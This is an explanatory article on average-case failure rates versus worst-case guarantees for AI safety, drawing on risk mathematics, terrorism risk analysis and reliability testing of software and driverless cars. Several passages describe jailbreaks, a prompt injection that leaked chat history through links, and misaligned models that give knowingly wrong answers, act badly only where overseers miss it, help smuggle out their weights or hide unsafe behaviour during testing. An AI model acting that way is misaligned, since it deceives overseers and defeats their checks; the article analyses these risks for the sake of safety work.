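# Average-case and worst-case safety standards for AI accidents, misuse and misalignment

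## What are average-case estimates and worst-case guarantees?

An average-case estimate measures how often an AI system fails in ordinary use. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that nothing in a stated set of inputs or situations makes the system fail. A low average failure rate doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee, because a system that almost never fails by chance may fail every time for a person who knows what to type. Engineers, statisticians and financial firms had to choose between planning for the typical outcome and planning for the worst one long before AI existed, and most of the mathematics below comes from them.

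### Models, agents and safeguards

Most of the systems at issue are built on a language model. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns general patterns from them. In post-training, developers steer it towards the behaviour they want, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Nobody writes a rule for each possible request, so nobody can find the model's failures by reading its code.

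A model usually produces its reply by sampling. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a harmless reply on one try and a harmful reply on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five small models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always took the most likely next word, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each.

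People use AI models as parts of larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, plus software that lets it plan and act over many steps. An agent's input includes the user's request and every web page, email and file it reads while working. It can fail in the actions it takes as well as in the text it writes.

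A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model, chiefly through post-training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, adds monitoring for suspicious use and limits on who may use the most dangerous capabilities.

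The two main attacks on these systems are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes an adversarial user who designs prompts to draw out objectionable content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which injected text could make Amazon's business assistant Q produce links that, when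 clicked, sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server.

### The two definitions as formulas

Write $x$ for an input, meaning everything the system reads before it responds. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on that input, a number that is larger the worse the outcome. For a plain yes-or-no failure, $L(x)$ is the probability that the system fails when it receives $x$; it has to be a probability because replies are random. The average-case quantity is then

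$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,L(x).$$

Here $D$ is the natural distribution, the mix of inputs a system meets in ordinary use when nobody is looking for its failures, and $D(x)$ is the share of that mix that input $x$ makes up. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. With yes-or-no failures, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the failure rate. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, so testers estimate it by drawing a sample of inputs and counting the failures.

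A worst-case guarantee has the form

$$\max_{x \in S} L(x) \le b.$$

$S$ is the stated set of inputs, $\max$ takes the largest loss over that set, and $b$ is the maximum loss allowed. In the strictest version, $b$ is zero, so the system never fails on any input in $S$, whatever the random draw. The distribution $D$ does not appear, so a rare input counts as much as a common one.

Each formula depends on something a person has to choose. For the guarantee, this is the set $S$. In experiments with image classifiers on a standard collection of small photographs, Robey defined $S$ as every altered version of a photograph in which no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its full range, a change that is hard to see. A guarantee over that set would cover only those alterations, so it would not cover a rotated photograph.

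An average-case estimate requires choosing a prompt distribution $D$, and that choice matters more than a bare percentage suggests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated artificial prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model and estimated how often twelve target models responded with extremely long output. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They treat a failure probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading their figures as rates for real-world use.

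Evidence also affects the two claims very differently. One failing input refutes a strict guarantee over any set that contains it, but barely changes an estimate based on a million samples. Qi and colleagues observe that security researchers largely dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming, a deliberate search for failures, shows where and how a model fails but not how probable that failure is.

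Developers can use the same two expressions as training goals. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, minimising average loss means choosing $\theta$ to make $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L_\theta(x)]$ small. Qi and colleagues characterise most work on accidents this way, including refusal training on a fixed collection of bad requests. Work on attacks is a minimax problem, $\min_\theta \max_{x \in S} L_\theta(x)$, in which the defender chooses the weights to minimise the highest loss an attacker can then cause by choosing an input from $S$.

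### One failure in a million

Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests and serves ten million requests a day. The expected number of failures is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10 \text{ per day}.$$

The actual count varies around ten. If the failures are independent of one another, a day with none at all comes about once in 22,000 days, or roughly every sixty years. Real services can be much larger than this. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, and a billion requests at the same rate would bring a thousand failures. They run the sum for a service with a million requests a day and get one failure a day on average. (An average of one does not mean one every day: the chance of at least one failure in a million tries is about 63 percent.)

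Now suppose that the failures all come from one particular request, which makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic and fails whenever anyone sends it. Someone who knows that request can cause the failure every time. Qi and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who controls a route to failure that would occur by chance once in a million times may be able to exploit it 100 percent of the time. If the attacker sends the request a thousand times a day, the daily count of failures rises from about 10 to about 1,010. The estimate of one in a million is still correct for $D$, but the traffic no longer follows $D$.

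The example depends on why failures are rare. A second model might also fail once in a million requests, but because of random sampling, with failures equally likely whatever the user types. An attacker would then gain nothing by choosing a particular request. The two models have identical average-case estimates, but the largest value of $L(x)$ is 1 for the first and one in a million for the second. An attacker could still make the second model fail by asking repeatedly, but would need about a million tries per failure.

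The measurements by Angell and colleagues suggest that real models fall between these two extremes. Some requests almost never fail, some fail often, and many fail once in thousands of tries. A request that fails once in 10,000 tries looks safe to a tester who sends it five times, but anyone who can automate the request can send it often enough to get a failure.

### Quantile standards

Some standards fall between the mean and the maximum, using measures that cover only the bad end of the distribution, such as the worst 1 percent of cases. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) surveys these measures, which began in finance as a way to calculate how much money banks and insurers should hold against losses.

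The simplest is the quantile. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the quantile $Q(\alpha)$ is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. Requiring $Q(0.99) \le b$ means that at most 1 percent of cases may have a loss above $b$. The requirement doesn't limit how large those losses can be, so a loss just above $b$ counts the same as a catastrophic one.

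The superquantile, which finance calls conditional value at risk, closes that gap by averaging over the tail:

$$\bar{Q}(\alpha) = Q(\alpha) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; L - Q(\alpha)\}\big].$$

The term $\max\{0, L - Q(\alpha)\}$ is the amount by which a loss $L$ exceeds the quantile, or zero if it doesn't. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ averages this excess over the worst cases alone. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the whole expression equals the mean loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible loss, so raising $\alpha$ moves the measure from the average-case standard toward the worst-case one.

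Royset gives an example in which the choice of measure changes which of two options looks better. Both have an average loss of −1/3 (a negative loss is a gain), but the first option's loss can reach 1, while the second's can't exceed 1/3. The first looks slightly better by the 0.8 quantile (0.106 against 0.122) but clearly worse by the 0.8 superquantile (0.404 against 0.230), because the superquantile takes account of how large the losses above the quantile are.

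Researchers have applied these measures to machine learning. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms from language models, compares models mainly by their mean risk on the worst 5 percent of prompts. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives statistical bounds on similar quantities, such as the average loss for the worst-off 15 percent of a population. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses a related standard that considers small random changes to an input and counts a failure only if the probability of an error exceeds a tolerance $\rho$. Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives a worst-case standard, and raising it makes the standard less strict.

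Quantiles and superquantiles fully reveal rare failures only when the level $\alpha$ is extremely close to 1. For the model with the one bad request, the 0.99 quantile is zero because far more than 99 percent of requests never fail, and the 0.99 superquantile is one in ten thousand. The superquantile rises to 1 only when $\alpha$ reaches 0.999999. Even then, it covers only inputs to which $D$ gives some probability. It excludes a gibberish string that works as a jailbreak but that no ordinary user would send, while a worst-case guarantee can include that string in $S$.

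### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Whether anyone will look for the bad request depends on who is involved and what they want. Shah and colleagues group AI risks into four areas along roughly those lines, using features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent".

In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. One example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checks, although the model knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" is used broadly here, and also covers biases the model learned in training and cases where training taught it that a harmful action is good.

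Mistakes, more often called accidents, are harms that neither the user nor the AI system intended or foresaw, and they involve no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, causing an outage. The fourth area, structural risks, covers harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented. Because such harm has no single system whose failures one could count or rule out, the choice between an average-case and a worst-case standard mostly concerns accidents, misuse and misalignment.

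Shah and colleagues write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle its weights out of the laboratory, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Prompt injection doesn't quite fit their definition of misuse, which depends on the user's intent, because the user is innocent. A slightly wider definition would cover any harm that a person deliberately causes by using or manipulating an AI system, including prompt injection.

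Intent can be hard to determine. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area of casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Those users may not have planned to hurt anyone, but their inputs were not a representative sample of ordinary use.

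## When does a risk call for a worst-case standard?

A risk calls for a worst-case standard when the source of a system's inputs responds to where the system fails. Wind pushes on every door in a street alike, so the share of unlatched doors is a good guide to how many will blow open. A burglar tries handles until one opens, so a single unlocked door is enough to let him into a house.

An average-case estimate assumes that the input distribution $D$ does not depend on the losses $L(x)$. This assumption fails under selection, when inputs become more common because they cause a failure that some person or process favours. The more effective the selection, the closer the failure rate gets to the highest $L(x)$ within reach. Search matters more than bad intent, so a process with no ill intent that keeps favouring failing inputs can add more to the failure rate than a hostile user who gives up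 after one obvious request. A misaligned model could do the selecting itself, by acting badly only where its overseers would miss it.

Qi and colleagues use expected risk for accidents because they consider accident risks fairly stable once identified. A large enough dataset therefore gives reasonable probabilities for the common faults, although rare surprises can still occur. They use a minimax game for attacks because attackers need only one weak point and keep changing their methods, which makes past frequencies a weaker guide. Aviation also treats the two problems separately. It uses equipment standards and operating procedures to prevent accidents, and passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors to stop attackers.

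### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no skill can benefit from trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, 100 attempts give about a 1 percent chance of success, 10,000 attempts give 63 percent, and 30,000 give 95 percent.

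The formula describes an attacker who learns nothing from failure. Someone who guesses at random and forgets each guess has a 63 percent chance of opening a lock with a four-digit code within 10,000 tries, while someone who never repeats a guess is certain to open it. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, 40 tries are enough, because the person can work out the digits one at a time. A chatbot's reply can give an attacker the same kind of feedback, since a partial answer shows which wording came closer. The attacker can also reuse whatever worked or post it online for others, and from then on $p$ may be close to 1.

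Independence can also fail in the defender's favour. Suppose 1 percent of harmful requests always succeed and the other 99 percent never do. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it a hundred times has a 1 percent chance of success, not the 63 percent the formula gives. Trying different requests removes that protection. A defender can also limit $k$, and Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors.

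### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had this argument about terrorism well before language models were in wide use. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods from the study of reactor accidents. A common version multiplies the probability of an attack (the threat) by the probability that an attempted attack succeeds (the vulnerability) and by the harm if it succeeds (the consequence).

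*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that this formula can misdirect spending on defences. Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

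Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the probabilistic approach, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may know things the analyst doesn't, including the analyst's own results. For example, if experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two as well defended and the bottom two as impractical. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong.

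Their main example has two targets. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B will protect B's target heavily, because expected deaths are then $0.6 \times 100{,}000 = 60{,}000$, compared with 120,000 if the defences are split.

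Suppose, as Brown and Cox's example does not, that the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. With B heavily protected, attacking A would kill an expected $0.3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 300{,}000$ people and attacking B only 60,000, so the attacker chooses A. Protecting B, the likelier target, has made the outcome far worse than the analyst predicted, and worse than splitting the protection would have.

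Brown and Cox get a similar result with an attacker who cares only about success and never sees the defences. This attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work and switches to A if it wouldn't. Protecting B then saves 540,000 lives in expectation, and splitting saves 576,000. The table gives expected deaths for these cases and for an attacker who can investigate both plans.

| What the attacker does | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
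|---|---:|---:|
| Chooses B on the original odds | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Sees the defences and maximises expected deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Checks B first and turns to A if B would fail | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Checks both and prefers A if both would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the smallest worst entry, which here means splitting. Brown and Cox recommend a general version of this, called robust optimisation:

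$$\min_a \max_{P \in U} \mathbb{E}_P[L_a].$$

Here $a$ is the defence, $L_a$ is the loss under that defence, and $U$ is the set of probability distributions that fit what the defender knows. If $U$ contains a single distribution, the formula gives the average-case standard. If $U$ contains every distribution over a set of inputs $S$, the formula gives the worst-case standard over $S$, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst input.

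The simple average-case analysis is still right, even against an intelligent attacker, if nothing the attacker could learn would change the choice of attack. Suppose the attacker's research could only move B's chance of success to 40 or 80 percent, and A's to 25 or 35 percent. B would always be the better choice for an attacker who wants only success, so protecting B would be correct.

That knowledge can be hard to see in past data. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, elite attackers succeed 50 percent of the time with type A attacks and 91 percent with type B, and ordinary attackers succeed 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. Overall, 46 percent of past type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 percent of type B, because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the type B. A defender who saw only these totals might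 focus on A, but a defence that pushes attackers from A to B would roughly double their success rate.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods built on toy examples would scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also questioned the standard of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision that Ezell had cited for a US military system for forecasting crises. An evaluation of the system had found that naive models, which relied largely on past values of what they were predicting, came close to that standard, even though a model built only on past values would miss every new outbreak of conflict.

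The counterexamples show that the formula fails as a general method, but Ezell's point about scale is fair, because one method's failure doesn't mean that another works. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) provides some evidence on scale. It reports that students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had carried out more than 100 studies of power, water, transport and other networks, and that published examples used models of attackers and defenders. This shows that analysts can apply the models to real infrastructure, but not that the resulting defences stop attacks.

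The National Research Council's review mostly agreed with the critics. The council rated the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes near the state of the art, but judged the multiplication formula inadequate for terrorism because a choice that changes one factor also changes the others. It also cited Norman Rasmussen, who had led a landmark study of reactor accidents and warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The council recommended replacing fixed probabilities with game theory, attacker-defender scenarios, or Bayesian methods that update the probability of an attack as evidence comes in, rather than rejecting probabilities altogether. Ezell's side can accept that recommendation without giving up probabilistic analysis, so the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

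### Other reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI alignment often assume that things will go as badly as possible, and an adversary is only one of the reasons. The other reasons support different conclusions, so it helps to know which one applies.

A bad outcome can be likely even when nothing is aiming for it, because most of the available options may be bad. For example, training might produce a misaligned model simply because most of the models that would score well in training are misaligned. If a share $g$ of the candidates is acceptable, a random draw goes wrong with probability $1-g$, whereas an adversary who picks the candidate can make it go wrong whenever $g$ is less than 1. Raising $g$ from 50 to 99 percent therefore cuts the chance of a bad random draw from 50 to 1 percent, but it doesn't stop the adversary. For the same reason, knowing that only a tiny fraction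 of an AI system's possible actions would be disastrous is reassuring if the system picks at random, but not if it is looking for a disastrous one.

Researchers may also choose a worst-case standard because they want a solution that works in as many situations as possible. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, although usually nobody is. A method that survives constant eavesdropping also works without it. If no such method exists, they learn that the channel needs some other protection. The assumption is a choice about which problem to solve, so it can be useful even if eavesdroppers are rare.

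Another argument is that effort does the most good where success and failure are about equally likely. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances. A small advance then raises the chance in proportion to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the current chance of success. That product is 0.25 when $P$ is 50 percent and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1 or 99 percent, so the same advance raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 percent. Optimists should therefore prepare for situations worse than they expect, and pessimists should work on situations better than they expect. The calculation leaves out how many people are already working on each case and how easy it is to make progress on, either of which could change the answer.

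Many small dangers can also add up. If a project can fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is 63 percent, by the same formula as for repeated attempts. This is a reason to work through the list of dangers, but it doesn't require a guarantee against each one. If the only concern is that planners tend to be too optimistic, more pessimistic estimates are enough to correct for it.

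Many worst-case assumptions also make machine learning problems impossible to solve. Learning depends on new cases resembling old ones in some way. If new cases can differ from old ones in any way at all, the training data doesn't help with them. Any system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, because the average harm can't exceed the maximum, but there may be no system that meets the worst-case standard.

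Researchers can weaken the worst-case standard by assuming the worst about only one thing, such as the wording of a request, and using ordinary statistics for the rest. Or they can require low regret, meaning that a system does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. A system can sometimes achieve this even when an adversary chooses the sequence of cases and accurate prediction is hopeless.

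### Is ordinary safety engineering enough for mistakes?

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of most of Google DeepMind's safety plan because no adversary is involved. They argue that testing and other standard practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They concede that such harm is rare partly because they define it as incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. They conclude that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on that scale.

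The argument is right about selection, because nothing deliberately pairs a worn transmission line with an AI agent that will overload it. But the comparison with human mistakes also requires AI errors to be about as independent of one another as human ones, and copies of a single model may all make the same error at once. Suppose 1,000 human operators each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading an unusual signal. About ten will misread it, and even in the worst 1 percent of cases the number is only around 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model have a 1 percent chance of all misreading the signal and otherwise all read it correctly. The expected number of errors is still ten, but in the worst 1 percent of cases it is 1,000. Measures of the tail, such as the superquantile, would reveal this difference. A minimax standard isn't necessary, because nothing is choosing the signal.

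The plan's remedies for mistakes go beyond measuring a failure rate. Shah and colleagues list four: making systems more capable, releasing them in stages, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, and using "shields" that verify whether an AI system's actions are safe. A shield that works is in effect a worst-case guarantee limited to the actions it covers. Keeping systems away from extreme stakes depends on their deployers' restraint, and a company under commercial pressure may not exercise it. Selection can also happen without an adversary, because an agent that tries many routes to a goal may come across a harmful one without meaning any harm.

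### High stakes without an adversary

The size of a possible loss is a separate reason for caution. If one failure would do a thousand times as much damage as another, it has to be a thousand times rarer to carry the same expected loss. Irreversible harm calls for even more caution, because there may be no later successes to offset it. An irreversible catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 9.5 percent chance of happening within a century.

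*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and less reversible. One precedent is commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failures is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy, because AI alignment has no comparable accident records, its failure modes are poorly defined, and conditions keep changing.

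The aviation target is still a failure rate, though a very low one. Engineers can use it because metal fatigue is no more likely on the flights where it would do the most damage. If something selected for the most damaging failures, as an adversary would, the measured rate would be a bad prediction of the real one. High stakes alone lower the rate that people should accept. When that rate is too low to measure, such as one in a billion, a guarantee over a limited set of situations may be more practical even without an adversary.

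According to Navaie, adversarial behaviour adds a difficulty that conventional high-reliability engineering largely doesn't face, because an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Passing a test, even many times, is then weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Mixed cases

Selection for failing requests can be weak or strong. If curiosity makes people a thousand times as likely to send the failing request from the earlier example, which makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic, about one request in a thousand fails. That is a thousand times the original estimate, but far below the 100 percent that a determined attacker could reach. A developer can get a usable average-case estimate for curious users from real traffic after release, but has to keep updating it because an amusing trick can spread quickly.

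People can also respond to a safeguard without looking for its failures. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does get through. An estimate of flood damage that holds the number of houses fixed will therefore be too low. Similarly, if users come to trust an AI system and give it more important work, its failures could do more damage.

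Many systems face both accidents and attacks, and a developer who applies one standard to everything will neglect one of them. Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's 2023 technical reports on its Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI itself. A developer who focuses too much on attackers, on the other hand, may discard an inexpensive measure that a determined attacker can get around but that still prevents accidents. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already defeated still made the classifiers substantially more robust to common distortions.

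## How much testing does it take to establish an accident rate?

Establishing a very low accident rate takes an enormous amount of testing, even without an adversary searching for the system's failures. To show that a system fails less than once in a million requests, testers need about three million requests without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

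### The rule of three

As with repeated attacks, $n$ independent trials that each fail with probability $p$ all pass without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a clean run unlikely. With the usual cutoff of 5 percent, the highest value they can't rule out solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

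For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The 95 percent means that a system exactly at the bound would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing the test, not that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being lower. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

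A test that allows no failures in three million requests can also reject a good system. If the target is one failure per million requests, a system that fails once per ten million still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once during the test. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million requests to support the same claim.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft, trains and reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

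They then checked two possible shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. Faster testing doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. A language model that answers separate requests is closer to the first case, because testers can run many requests at once.

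Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and suppose that the observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, low rates are more plausible than high ones, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives another $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the rates gives

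$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without an accident therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and about a 9 percent chance of another ten thousand. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch a billion accident-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

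Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might well build software this reliable, but wouldn't know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. They described two ways regulators dealt with this. Guidance for aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good engineering practice. British guidance for nuclear plants assumed that safety software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands can be tested, since 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support it.

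### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so matching them with 95 percent confidence takes

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the corresponding distance for injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

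Testing requires the fewest miles if no deaths occur. Once deaths occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 of them, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015.

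That project became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, about the distance in the first calculation. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers that distance still too short for a statistically significant comparison.

A record with no fatal crashes can prove little about the fatal crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, the rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Even at the human rate, Waymo would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the miles studied.

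The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger:

| Source | Miles | Outcome | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | 271 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
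| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The two sources report nearly the same relative reduction in injury crashes, although their absolute rates differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo counts any alleged injury, adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues judged each crash by whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

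The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. Part of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars, since nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. But Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, but not for other companies' cars, because those companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate their rates.

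### Four assumptions behind an accident rate

A measured rate predicts future accidents only if the tests resemble actual use. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and comes from cities with hardly any snow. Suppose a car has one serious crash per 100 million miles on dry roads and one per million on snow. Tests on dry roads would give the first figure, but in a city where 5 percent of driving is on snow, the true rate would be about six times as high. Tests overstate the rate if testers concentrate on difficult cases, as they often do when looking for bugs. The problem is harder if a system can recognise a test and behave differently, because collecting more test results doesn't correct the error.

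The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers send 3,000 different requests to a language model 1,000 times each and see no failures. If each request either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the rule of three gives a bound of one in a thousand. Counting all three million trials as independent would give one in a million, which is too low. Deliberately spreading the tests across different kinds of request tends to make the bound a little too high.

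Backup systems raise the same difficulty. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, they would fail together on one in 100 million if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the gain from a second version was much smaller than that. An input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the other's, so multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure.

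Estimating an accident rate this way also assumes that neither the system nor the world changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them up would leave too little data on each. The pooled crash rate is too high for the current cars if newer releases are better, and too low if an update has introduced a fault, which can take some time to show up in the pooled data. At Waymo's reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, a release would take about ten weeks to cover 40 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, those miles alone could not support an upper bound lower than 7.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

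Fixing a bug also changes the program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that in some large systems a new fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. The human accident rate used for comparison can change too. According to Kalra and Paddock, deaths per 100 million miles of American driving fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so comparing a new self-driving car with old figures for human drivers makes the car look better than it is.

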